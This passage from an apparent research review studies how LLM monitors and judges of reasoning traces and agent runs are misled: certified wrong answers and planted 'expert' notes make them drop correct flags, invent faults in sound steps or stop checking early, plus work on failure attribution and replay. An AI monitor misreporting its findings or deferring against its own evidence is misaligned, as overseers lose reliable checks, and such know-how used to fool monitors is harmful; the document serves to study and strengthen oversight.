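Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, found the opposite tendency. They took 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then read the altered solutions, without a reference answer, and named the first step that did not follow.

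The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the original solutions, which had none. On average, they placed the error too early, by 0.44 steps for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.82 for GPT-4.1 and 1.20 for o4-mini.

Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. The false alarms on untouched solutions support this, because a judge that often objects to sound steps will tend to do so before it reaches the planted fault. The design also contributes, because all the planted faults lay between 30% and 90% of the way through, about 60% on average, whereas random guesses would average about halfway. In a solution of the median length, 13 steps, random guesses would be about 1.3 steps too early on average.

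The traces also differ in how far the error spreads. Mittal and Arike changed one line and left the rest alone, so the later steps still lead to the original conclusion. In a natural wrong-answer trace, the error usually makes every number that depends on it false too, so a monitor could plausibly flag many late steps. This difference alone could make flags fall late in one study and early in the other, so the contrast does not prove that knowing the answer makes monitors flag later steps. The shift within the physics study is better evidence, because the traces there were the same with and without the answer.

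In a simpler task, Mittal and Arike's judges saw a solution only up to one chosen step and decided whether that step followed. They rejected 83% to 95% of the altered steps and 10% to 30% of the originals. So models can catch a false step in a mathematics solution without seeing how the argument ends, at least when they are told which step to check. In the physics study, where monitors judged every step in turn, hiding the later steps raised the share of missed errors from 38.3% to 42.2%.

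### Changing the answer under an unchanged trace

Wrong-answer traces and correct-answer flawed traces may contain different kinds of mistake, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an answer swap. They kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt still warned that a correct final answer can follow a false step. They ran seven monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its fixed settings make its verdicts more random, and they chose the traces and the three main comparisons before the first run.

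In one version, they took 82 wrong-answer traces and certified each trace's own answer as correct. This is like giving a monitor trace B and telling it that 108 m is correct. In the other, they took 50 clean traces and certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This is like giving a monitor trace A and telling it that the trace should have reached 108 m. The table shows how the share of flagged traces changed.

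| Monitor | Wrong-answer traces: own answer certified, compared with the true answer | Wrong-answer traces: own answer certified, compared with no answer | Clean traces: false answer certified, compared with the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.195 | −0.183 | +0.208 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.561 | −0.232 | +0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.744 | −0.244 | +0.720 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.815 | −0.585 | +0.660 |
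| Grok 4.3 | −0.793 | −0.268 | +0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.720 | −0.573 | +0.633 |
| Fable 5 | −0.787 | −0.641 | +0.658 |
| **Mean** | **−0.659** | **−0.389** | **+0.580** |

Telling monitors that a trace's wrong answer was correct cut flagging by 0.659 compared with giving them the true answer (interval 0.602 to 0.711). Across all seven monitors, 377 flags disappeared and one appeared. Flagging was also 0.389 lower than when monitors saw no answer (interval 0.333 to 0.447), so the false answer did more than cancel the benefit of a true one.

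Some of the lost flags could have been vague suspicions, so Yeadon and colleagues looked at 177 cases in which a monitor had named exactly the right step without the answer. Monitors passed only 2 of them when shown the true answer, but 98 (55%) when shown the trace's own wrong answer. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the main results, but the gap is large and all seven monitors moved in the same direction.

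If a monitor flags a step because it checked the work and found an error, it should flag that step no matter what answer it is shown, but more than half of these flags disappeared when the answer changed. Lucky guesses can't explain all of the losses, because by the estimate above, random placement would account for at most about 30% of the exact hits that monitors made without the answer. At least some monitors must have had a reason to reject a false step and then accepted it because the conclusion matched the answer they were shown.

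On the clean traces, the false answer raised flagging by 0.580 (interval 0.451 to 0.699). Monitors flagged 199 traces that they had passed with the true answer, and did the reverse 6 times. A monitor that found no error in any step but still believed the certified answer could have flagged the last step for contradicting it. At most 34 of the 199 new flags took this form. In the other 165 (83%), monitors placed the error at a step before the conclusion. Because the prompt also asked for a sentence naming the specific error, these monitors attributed a particular error to a sound step.

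This second result depends on the labels being accurate, because if the labellers missed real mistakes in "clean" traces, some of those accusations would be correct. The questions may also be harder than average, since each of the 50 traces comes from a question that at least one other model got wrong.

Skill at the task did not protect monitors from being misled by a wrong answer certified as correct. Without an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 83%. When the traces' own wrong answers were certified, they flagged 27% and 19%. Every other monitor flagged more than that when shown no answer, including Qwen2.5-72B, which flagged 37%. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash was fairly resistant, because it flags almost everything. Fable 5 reached its output limit on some traces and gave usable pairs of verdicts for only 38 of the 50 clean ones, but excluding it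 barely changes the average effects.

### Is it reasonable to defer?

A defender of the monitors could say that they only did what the prompt implied. If 108 m is the correct answer, there is good reason to doubt a monitor's objection to trace B, because most traces with correct answers are sound. The defence is even stronger for the clean traces, because if the certified answer is right, any trace that disagrees with it must contain an error and should be flagged.

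The monitors' own error rates give a rough idea of how much deference the evidence warrants. Without the answer, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the flawed traces and only 3.9% of the clean ones. Among traces with a correct answer, 24 were flawed and 130 were clean. A flag from Fable 5 on a trace with a correct answer should therefore leave these odds that the trace is flawed:

(24 / 130) × (0.726 / 0.039) ≈ 3.4 to 1

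That is a probability of about 77%. This is somewhat high, because errors behind correct answers are harder to catch, but halving Fable 5's sensitivity still gives 63%. Even if the certified answer is taken as certainly correct, Fable 5 had reason to keep a typical flag, yet it dropped about three quarters of its flags. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 44%, so dropping a typical flag was defensible. The defence therefore works for some monitors, but it is weakest for Fable 5, whose judgement was the most reliable.

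Trust in the answer also does not justify blaming a sound step. A certified answer of 108 m is evidence that trace A contains an error somewhere, but not that the formula in step 3 is false. A monitor familiar with the formula has excellent evidence that it is true.

Yeadon and colleagues' main reply does not depend on whether the monitors were rational. If changing one line of the prompt reverses the verdict on identical reasoning, a score obtained with that line in place measures reliance on the supplied answer as well as the ability to check an argument. The situation also arises without any experimenter, because benchmark keys contain errors. When a model reproduces a wrong reference answer, its flawed trace agrees with the key, and the key encourages the monitor to accept it. (The reverse case, in which a false solution leads graders to reject correct work, appeared earlier in the marking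 study.)

### Telling a judge that sound work has failed

In the answer swap, a monitor had to notice a mismatch before it could conclude that a trace was wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) told judges the verdict outright. The judges were language models that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, using tools to do things such as run code, query a database or open files. A judge that can gather its own evidence might be expected to trust that evidence.

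Each judge first assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessment with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from automatic checks, so they could count how often a judge abandoned a correct one.

Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 287 of its 747 correct verdicts (38%), GPT-OSS-120B 196 of 691 (28%), Qwen3-235B 169 of 707 (24%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 78 of 731 (11%). On four of the five task sets, judges were easier to turn against sound work than in favour of failed work.

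| Tasks | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File handling | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line work | 28% | 5% |
| Software repair | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that software repair is the exception because its records often include tests that the agent had already passed, and a passing test is hard to dismiss.

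Three language models compared each changed verdict with the judge's original run and sorted the changes by cause. The most common cause for the two Claude judges was what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the judge gathers the right evidence, draws the right conclusion and then sides with the note. It accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there with the right values, but failed the work, writing that it would "defer to the expert's judgment". The percentages are approximate because the sorting required judgement and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the three sorters.

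Other judges did invent faults. In one task, an agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that every file was in the right place, then argued that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would be run elsewhere. But a command the judge had just run showed that the backup folder was the one being assessed.

Another judge reasoned backward almost openly. The task required three distinct, non-empty editing macros, which are short recorded sequences of keystrokes. The judge verified that the agent had met every criterion, then tried to guess what the expert had objected to, writing "Pre-screener likely flagged: macros b and c are trivial". It then marked down the work for not having three meaningful macros, though the task did not require the macros to be meaningful. The judge's score for the work fell from 100 to 88.

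The remaining harmful changes came from judges that searched less and stopped at the first sign that the note was right. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead built its own tables with 12 invented rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and scored the work at 25% complete. When a note said the work was complete, the judge looked only at the small tables and gave 95%. A monitor that stops reading once a trace's answer matches the certified one would fail in much the same way.

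A judge that defers in a pass-or-fail task can just say "fail", but a monitor that has to name the first false step must find one to blame. This may be why so many of the new flags in the answer swap named a particular step. Similarly, Brown and colleagues found that judges fabricated most often when asked whether the task had succeeded, and less often on more subjective questions such as the quality of the work. Their explanation is that a judge can simply adjust a subjective rating, but has to make something up to contradict evidence it can check.

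#### Notes that name the fault

A note can also name the kind of error to expect. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed agent runs and marked each of seven or nine error types as present or absent. Brown and colleagues then added a note listing the error types and measured how many the model changed from absent to present.

The judge marked 65% of the remaining error types when given a note that the run contained these errors, but only 22% when given a note that an expert had flagged the errors and someone should verify them. It marked 62% when the note included the word "definitely" and 22% when it included "possibly". In a comparison of sources, a claim from a domain expert had the most effect (80%) and a claim from another language-model judge had the least (38%). Nobody had established which errors the runs contained, so some of the additional marks may have been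 correct. Still, the first two notes covered the same runs and error types and differed only in wording.

Even a hesitant note, from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished, led judges to abandon 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

Pointing a model to the wrong place tests a different kind of obedience. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gives a model faulty code and an instruction, written in the voice of a senior developer, that confidently blames a part of the code that is not the cause. The instruction must name a real variable, loop or condition so that it sounds plausible. The code does contain a bug, so the test is whether the model looks for it beyond the spot that the instruction names.

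Suspicion sometimes helps a monitor correct its mistakes. When the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment had started with a wrong verdict, the note pointed toward the right one, and they often switched to it. About a third of these corrections came from a decisive check that the judge had skipped the first time. In another 29% the judge just adopted the note's verdict, and in the rest it reconsidered evidence it already had. Telling a monitor that something is wrong can therefore make it look harder, as selective scrutiny would predict, but most of the corrections in this experiment didn't come from a new check.

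### Asking for the reason and the repair

A step number can be a guess, so an obvious remedy is to ask for the reason too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested whether judges that reach the right verdict can explain why it is right. Each judge chose between two answers to a question, one with a planted error, and gave a short reason for its choice. A judge choosing at random would be right half the time, so a correct choice alone is weak evidence that it found the error. Another language model then decided whether the reason identified the planted error.

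On a set of 245 difficult items, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are very uncertain (the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%), so the ranking of judges means little. Li and colleagues' evaluating model agreed with one human annotator on 92% of 120 reasons. In every disagreement, the human accepted a reason that the model rejected, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Even so, some judges clearly reached the right verdict without naming the right fault, and here nobody had told them which answer was wrong.

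Reviews of faulty code show more clearly which part of the explanation fails. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared models' explanations with the known bug in cases where the model had correctly rejected a program. Across five models and three sets of programs, the explanation described the symptoms correctly in 91% to 100% of cases but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. In the tram problem, the symptom is a total that is too high and the cause is a missing factor of one half. A model can see the symptom by comparing outputs, but it has to read the working to find the cause. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

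A monitor can also produce evidence on demand without judging much better. Brown and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.6 cite a specific observation for each requirement before passing or failing the work, but the share of correct verdicts it abandoned fell only from 18% to 16%. A second pass that overturned any failing verdict without a specific observed failure had the same small effect. A plain instruction to ignore earlier reviews and reach its own conclusion cut the share of abandoned correct verdicts to 5%, but the note then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The researchers wrote that instruction knowing what kind of note they were defending against, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

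Asking a model to repair an error can even lead it to report one that isn't there. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models required to explain and fix a program tended to assume it was defective, and so "corrected" code that already met its requirements. A request for a fix implies that something is wrong, much as a certified answer that contradicts a trace does. The paper proposes dropping the required fix and having the model list what the code should do before auditing it. Similarly, a reasoning monitor would decide whether a step is false before being asked how to fix it. The repair would then test the diagnosis, and the monitor would have no reason to report an error just to have something to repair.

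## Blaming a step when an agent is known to have failed

When an AI agent fails a task, its developers usually know that it failed and want to know why. Failure attribution means naming the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it. Tests of failure attribution use only failed runs, so the score measures only whether a judge identifies the right step or agent.

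The judge may or may not also see the correct answer to the task. Without it, the judge doesn't know what the run should have produced but still knows that the run failed.

### The decisive step and the first false step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out the task and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Take a run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Let τ(i, t) be the run that results from replacing that action with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones. The mistake is decisive if:

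Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the judge has to name the earliest.

In an invented run, four agents work out how many more visitors a museum had from July to September than from October to December. The museum's report gives 70,000 and 40,000, so the correct answer is 30,000.

| Step | Agent | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | States that the report lists visitors by month (it lists them by quarter) |
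| 2 | Reader | Opens the report and finds the quarterly table |
| 3 | Reader | Copies 55,000 for July to September, from the wrong row, and 40,000 for October to December |
| 4 | Analyst | 55,000 − 40,000 = 15,000 |
| 5 | Checker | Has instructions to compare the figures with the report, but approves them without opening it |
| 6 | Planner | Submits 15,000 |

Step 1 is the first false step, but it does no harm because the Reader finds the right table anyway. Even if the Planner had described the report correctly, the Reader would still have copied the wrong row and the run would have failed. Correcting step 3 gives 30,000, so step 3 is the decisive step.

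This depends on how the later steps change. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, they change "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 1 would also fix the Reader's slip, so step 1 would count as decisive. The definition distinguishes the two steps only if the later agents can still make their own mistakes.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The Checker's job was to catch slips like the Reader's, so the run could still recover until step 5, and under this rule the Checker is to blame. A judge that named step 3, the correct answer on the other benchmark, would be wrong on TraceElephant.

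### Who&When with and without the answer

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that require web searches, file reading and similar work. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, judging from the logs what correcting a step would have changed. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

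GPT-4o then looked for the mistakes in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or used a binary search, repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Algorithm-built, with answer | Algorithm-built, without | Hand-built, with answer | Hand-built, without |
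| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right agent** | | | | |
| All at once | 54.3 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 26.0 | 34.5 | 32.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 30.1 | 51.7 | 36.2 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 29.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| **Right step** | | | | |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

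Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy was higher with the answer in every case. That is true of all six comparisons for naming the agent. For naming the step, accuracy was higher with the answer in three comparisons, the same in one and lower in two. The differences on the hand-built system are only one run each, too small to show whether the answer helps or hurts.

Showing GPT-4o the answer substantially raised step accuracy in two cases, both on the short, algorithm-built runs. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the step-by-step method and by 7 with binary search. Without the answer, all three methods did worse than random guessing on these runs. The answer therefore helped GPT-4o locate mistakes, but only with some methods and only where there were few steps to choose from.

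The benchmark's best-known results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages over both kinds of system and over judging with and without the correct answer. They therefore don't measure how well a judge does in either answer condition alone.

### Right agent, wrong step

The answer has a more consistent effect on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues tested five methods on three agent systems, and accuracy was lower without the answer in all 30 comparisons. The drops were moderate. A judge that could search the log with tools named the right agent in 65.9% of runs with the answer and 59.1% without it. It named the right step in 30.3% of runs with the answer and 26.1% without it.

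Without the answer, this judge picked the right agent more than twice as often as the right step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, count an average of 29 steps but only 2.1 agents in TraceElephant's runs from Magentic-One, so a random guess at the agent would be right about half the time. A developer who learns only which agent was at fault in such a run still has to do most of the work of finding the faulty step.

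Researchers have not settled on whether to show judges the reference answer. In *CoLFA*, a paper on an attribution method, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) give their judges the answer on Who&When but withhold it on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. Anyone who compares a method's scores on the two benchmarks is therefore also comparing judging with and without the answer.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the same prompts in both conditions, except for one line that stated the answer. They tested six prompting methods with GPT-4o on five sets of runs. Of the 30 step scores, 17 rose with the answer, 5 stayed the same and 8 fell. The step-by-step method improved on all five sets, and on one its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 59.3%. When the judge read the whole log at once, accuracy rose on two sets and fell on three. The answer may matter most to a judge that must decide before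 seeing how the run ends, since a judge with the whole log can often tell from the ending what went wrong.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, scores each step without asking a model for a verdict. It runs the log through a language model and measures how unusual the model's internal representation of each step is, compared with steps from other failed runs. It then passes some of the blame for a suspicious step back to the earlier steps that the model attended to while reading it. This second stage deals with what they call downstream contamination, in which the consequences of a mistake look worse than the mistake. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong link may produce one harmless-looking step followed by ten failed attempts to recover.

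Without the answer, SOAP identified the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-built Who&When runs and 34.5% of the hand-built ones, using a model with 9 billion parameters. The best prompted judge in the comparison scored 39.7% and 21.8%. Giving SOAP the answer did not raise its scores, which were 43.4% and 34.5%. These figures come from repeated tests on about 63 and 29 runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, so the method still needs some expert labels even though its reference runs have none.

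### A rule that reads nothing

A judge that names the right step may have learned only where the blamed step usually falls in benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined simulated airline and retail agents that failed without any error message. In most of these failures, the agent took no harmful action but stopped early or handed the customer to a human, leaving the task undone.

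When an agent fails by giving up, no single action ruins the run, so the labels by convention blame the point where it gave up, usually the end. On three sets of runs by Llama models, always blaming the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, well above every method that read the log. On sets from two other models, the same rule was right in only 15% and 41% of cases, so it scores high only on data in which giving up is the usual failure.

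To find out which failures had a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run's database changes. After each change, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required result, and counted the change as decisive if they could not. Of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 (11.1%) contained a decisive step. When they scored only those failures, the labelled steps fell nearer the middle of the run, and the accuracy of the best rule based on position alone dropped to near chance.

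The convention also marks judges wrong for reasonable answers. The model Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels on 41% of one set of airline failures and 5% of another. When its prompt explained that the decisive step of an unfinished task is the one where the agent gives up, agreement rose to 85% and 31%. Most of its original errors evidently came from reading "decisive" differently.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting whatever a rule can score without reading. Their positional lift is:

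L = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each candidate rule always names the same step (the first, middle or last), and a random guess serves as a further check. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't tested on the runs used to pick it, and the scores are averaged over many such splits. The analysis also includes an interval for L, a test of whether the judge beats the rule, and an adjustment for the number of methods compared.

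On the 34 airline failures of Llama-3.1-8B, always naming the last step has a step accuracy of 0.88, while the tested method has 0.53. This gives L = 0.53 − 0.88 = −0.35, or −0.36 when the rule is chosen on held-out runs. The method is much less accurate than a rule that doesn't require reading the run, though 53% would look impressive beside the Who&When results.

The same subtraction helps with the Who&When table. On the algorithm-built runs, the labeled steps tend to come early, and the best rule, always naming the first step, scores 0.159. Without the answer, the best of the three original methods scores 0.166, which is 0.007 higher than the rule, or less than one run in 126. With the answer, the best scores 0.255, nearly 0.10 higher than the rule. On the hand-built runs, always naming the last step scores about 0.12, and none of the original methods reaches that with or without the answer.

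Later methods do better. SOAP scored 0.476 without the answer, roughly 0.32 above the rule, though on only part of the data, and Naagarajan and Streif found several other published systems well above the rule. But in their own tests, only six of 30 comparisons between a method and its best rule showed a reliable gain. All six involved judges of mathematics solutions in *ProcessBench*, where a step's position is little help in finding the error. The correction is stricter than the random baseline that Yeadon and colleagues used for physics traces.

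### Replay as a test of blame

Even a careful judge can only infer from a log what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling finished logs cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue.

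A single successful rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The control for this is a placebo rerun, which restarts from the same step with the original action left in place. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned the comparison into a score they call causal repair:

causal repair = share of reruns that succeed after the correction − share that succeed after the placebo

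The runs come from a simulated online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries or refund recalled products, among other tasks. A program checks the result, for example whether every refund is correct to the cent, so no human label or model judge affects the score. The diagnosing model reads the whole log and is told that the run failed, but not what the program found. It then names one step and one replacement action. It cannot send the agent any advice.

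In one 44-step run, an agent failed because the required email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Three of the diagnoses gave quite different results.

| Diagnosis | Succeeded after correction | Succeeded after placebo | Causal repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 43: send a different email (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up an order (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
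| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The placebo matters most in the last row. When left alone from step 42, the agent usually fixed the problem itself, and the proposed correction prevented that. Across all the failures, restarting at a random step without changing anything led to success 27.7% of the time. Counting raw successes would attribute all of these recoveries to the diagnosing model.

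Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, at 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At the maximum, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15.2 points higher, which would have put it fourth.

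Replay also weakens the last-step shortcut. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene at the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. That is still well above zero, but the model had to work out a correct final action to get that score, whereas a labelled benchmark would have given full credit for the step number alone.

Agreement with other judges was a poor substitute for the rerun. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first, with 87% agreement, if the right step had been defined as the one the other models chose most often, but it ranked eighth on causal repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43.

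### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The diagnosing models knew that the run had failed. In a second test, Canale and Soulis showed supervisor models a run as it unfolded, without saying how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. The researchers mixed 25 runs that were going to succeed with the 62 failures, so this test could detect false alarms.

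Supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. Most of the successes came from a different agent than the failures did, so a supervisor could have recognised the agent's style instead of the problem. Canale and Soulis checked this for four supervisors by adding more successes from the agents that had produced the failures. False alarms were no more common on those agents' successes than on the others.

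Four models took both tests, which allows a comparison on the same 62 failures.

| Model | Causal repair after the failure | Causal repair live | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

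Three of the models did about as well live as afterwards, though the intervals are too wide to rule out differences of 10 points. GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse live, and was the worst of the four at preventing failures even though it was nearly the best at explaining them. Four models are too few to show how closely the two abilities are correlated, but this case shows that a diagnostic score is an unsafe basis for choosing a live supervisor.

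GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failed runs, but it tended to act too early and too indirectly. In 40% of the runs, it stepped in before the point it named when diagnosing the same run afterwards. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent can read the right document at step 10 and still make the wrong refund at step 40.

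The experiment can't show how much of the 14.5-point gap comes from knowing the outcome, because the live supervisor neither knew that the run would fail nor saw the later steps. It could also act only before irreversible actions, but that explains little of the gap, because 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's diagnoses named a point at which it could have acted live. Separating the effect of knowing the outcome from that of seeing the later steps would require a third condition, in which the supervisor watches the run unfold but knows from the start that it will fail.

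DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best live supervisors. It had also produced 41 of the 62 failures, so it was mostly supervising its own work.

### Where replay runs out

Replay requires restoring a system to an earlier state, and the restored copy may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state several times and continued from it with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

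The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed the divergence. Comparing copies with each other would never have exposed the fault, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to report how often restored runs match the original. None of the earlier methods they reviewed does this. The practical effect of such mismatches is still unclear, because the final result was the same in all 24 states and the experiment did not involve a language model.

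The tools in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop have no randomness, and before changing anything, the researchers checked that every earlier observation reappeared exactly. The agents still vary from one rerun to the next. With five reruns, the success rate for one diagnosis can change only in steps of 20 points. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time. Its score on a single failure moved by an average of 21 points, but its overall score moved by only 3.5, so replay is better for rating a model than for identifying the step to blame in one run.

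Chance also limits which failures replay can examine. Canale and Soulis collected 124 clean failures and kept 62, because in the others the agent could often succeed on another attempt. A failure that disappears when the agent tries again gives little reason to blame any step. Blaming one anyway can do harm. Nakayashiki's agents, for example, dropped a good tool after writing themselves a lesson from a chance failure.

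The problem is worse with more capable agents. In 210 attempts at one type of task, the stronger agent Qwen 3.8 Flash failed consistently on only three, and none of them passed the final stability check. Testing corrections on a frontier agent would also have required 10 to 100 times as much compute per intervention, so all the agents in the study are small models.

Some failures have no single decisive step. For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models found a repair, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, 81% of 143 logs have more than one marked error. A run can also have several good places for a repair. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the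 refund could rescue the run. Causal repair gives credit for both because it identifies where a correction works, which may be long after the failure began.

An agent that stops too soon raises a different difficulty, because no step it took put the goal out of reach. The share of failures with a decisive step, one that did put the goal out of reach, varies widely with the agent and the task. By Naagarajan and Streif's test, none of Mistral-Small-24B's 30 airline failures had a decisive step, while 87% of GPT-4.1's 199 telecom failures did. They recommend that every benchmark publish this share alongside its labels.

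## Evaluation designs that control for knowledge of the answer

Researchers auditing written reasoning usually keep the trace fixed and change what the monitor knows, whereas in replay they test a diagnosis by changing one action and letting the agent continue. They can vary the monitor's knowledge in several ways, and each rules out only some explanations of a high score.

### An answer-blind arm and separate scores

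The simplest control is to run the monitor again without the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues recommend this for any evaluation meant to measure how well a monitor checks reasoning. The difference between the two scores shows how much the monitor's performance depends on being given the answer. Even in the second run, the monitor may find errors without following the argument, by solving the problem itself or remembering the answer from training.

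Adding the answer also makes the prompt longer and usually brings instructions for using it. Brown and colleagues faced a similar problem in their study of misleading notes, so they tested a placebo note of the same length. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the placebo, so the effect of the expert's note came from what it claimed. An audit could similarly put an irrelevant line where the reference answer would go.

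Evaluators can also score each type of trace separately. In the physics experiment, this showed that the gain in error detection came from wrong-answer traces. Existing benchmarks often contain the data for such a split. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in *ProcessBench* end in a wrong answer, and the other 521 reach the right one. A program that only compared answers would therefore have a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.765) / 2, or about 0.88. The benchmark's F1 score pools the two groups of flawed solutions.

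Even when traces with right and wrong final answers are scored separately, the errors in one group may be harder to detect than those in the other. A high flag rate on wrong-answer traces alone could come from careful reading or from automatically rejecting any trace with a wrong answer.

### Committing to a verdict before seeing the answer

Evaluators can also have a monitor commit to a verdict before it sees the answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, monitors that then saw the answer flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed traces with correct answers. Some monitors' rates are based on very few traces (DeepSeek V4 Flash had first passed only one of each kind), but every monitor with enough traces to judge showed the same pattern.

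Models often change a verdict simply because someone asks again. The researchers therefore added a reconsideration control, in which the monitor saw its first verdict and could revise it but did not learn the answer. The rates above are raw, but for flags that monitors withdrew, the researchers subtracted the control:

net withdrawal = share withdrawn after seeing the answer − share withdrawn after only reconsidering

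Net withdrawal was 0.414 on clean traces, where dropping the flag is right, and 0.189 on flawed traces with correct answers, where doing so discards a correct judgement. A monitor that used the answer well would have high net withdrawal on clean traces and close to zero on flawed ones.

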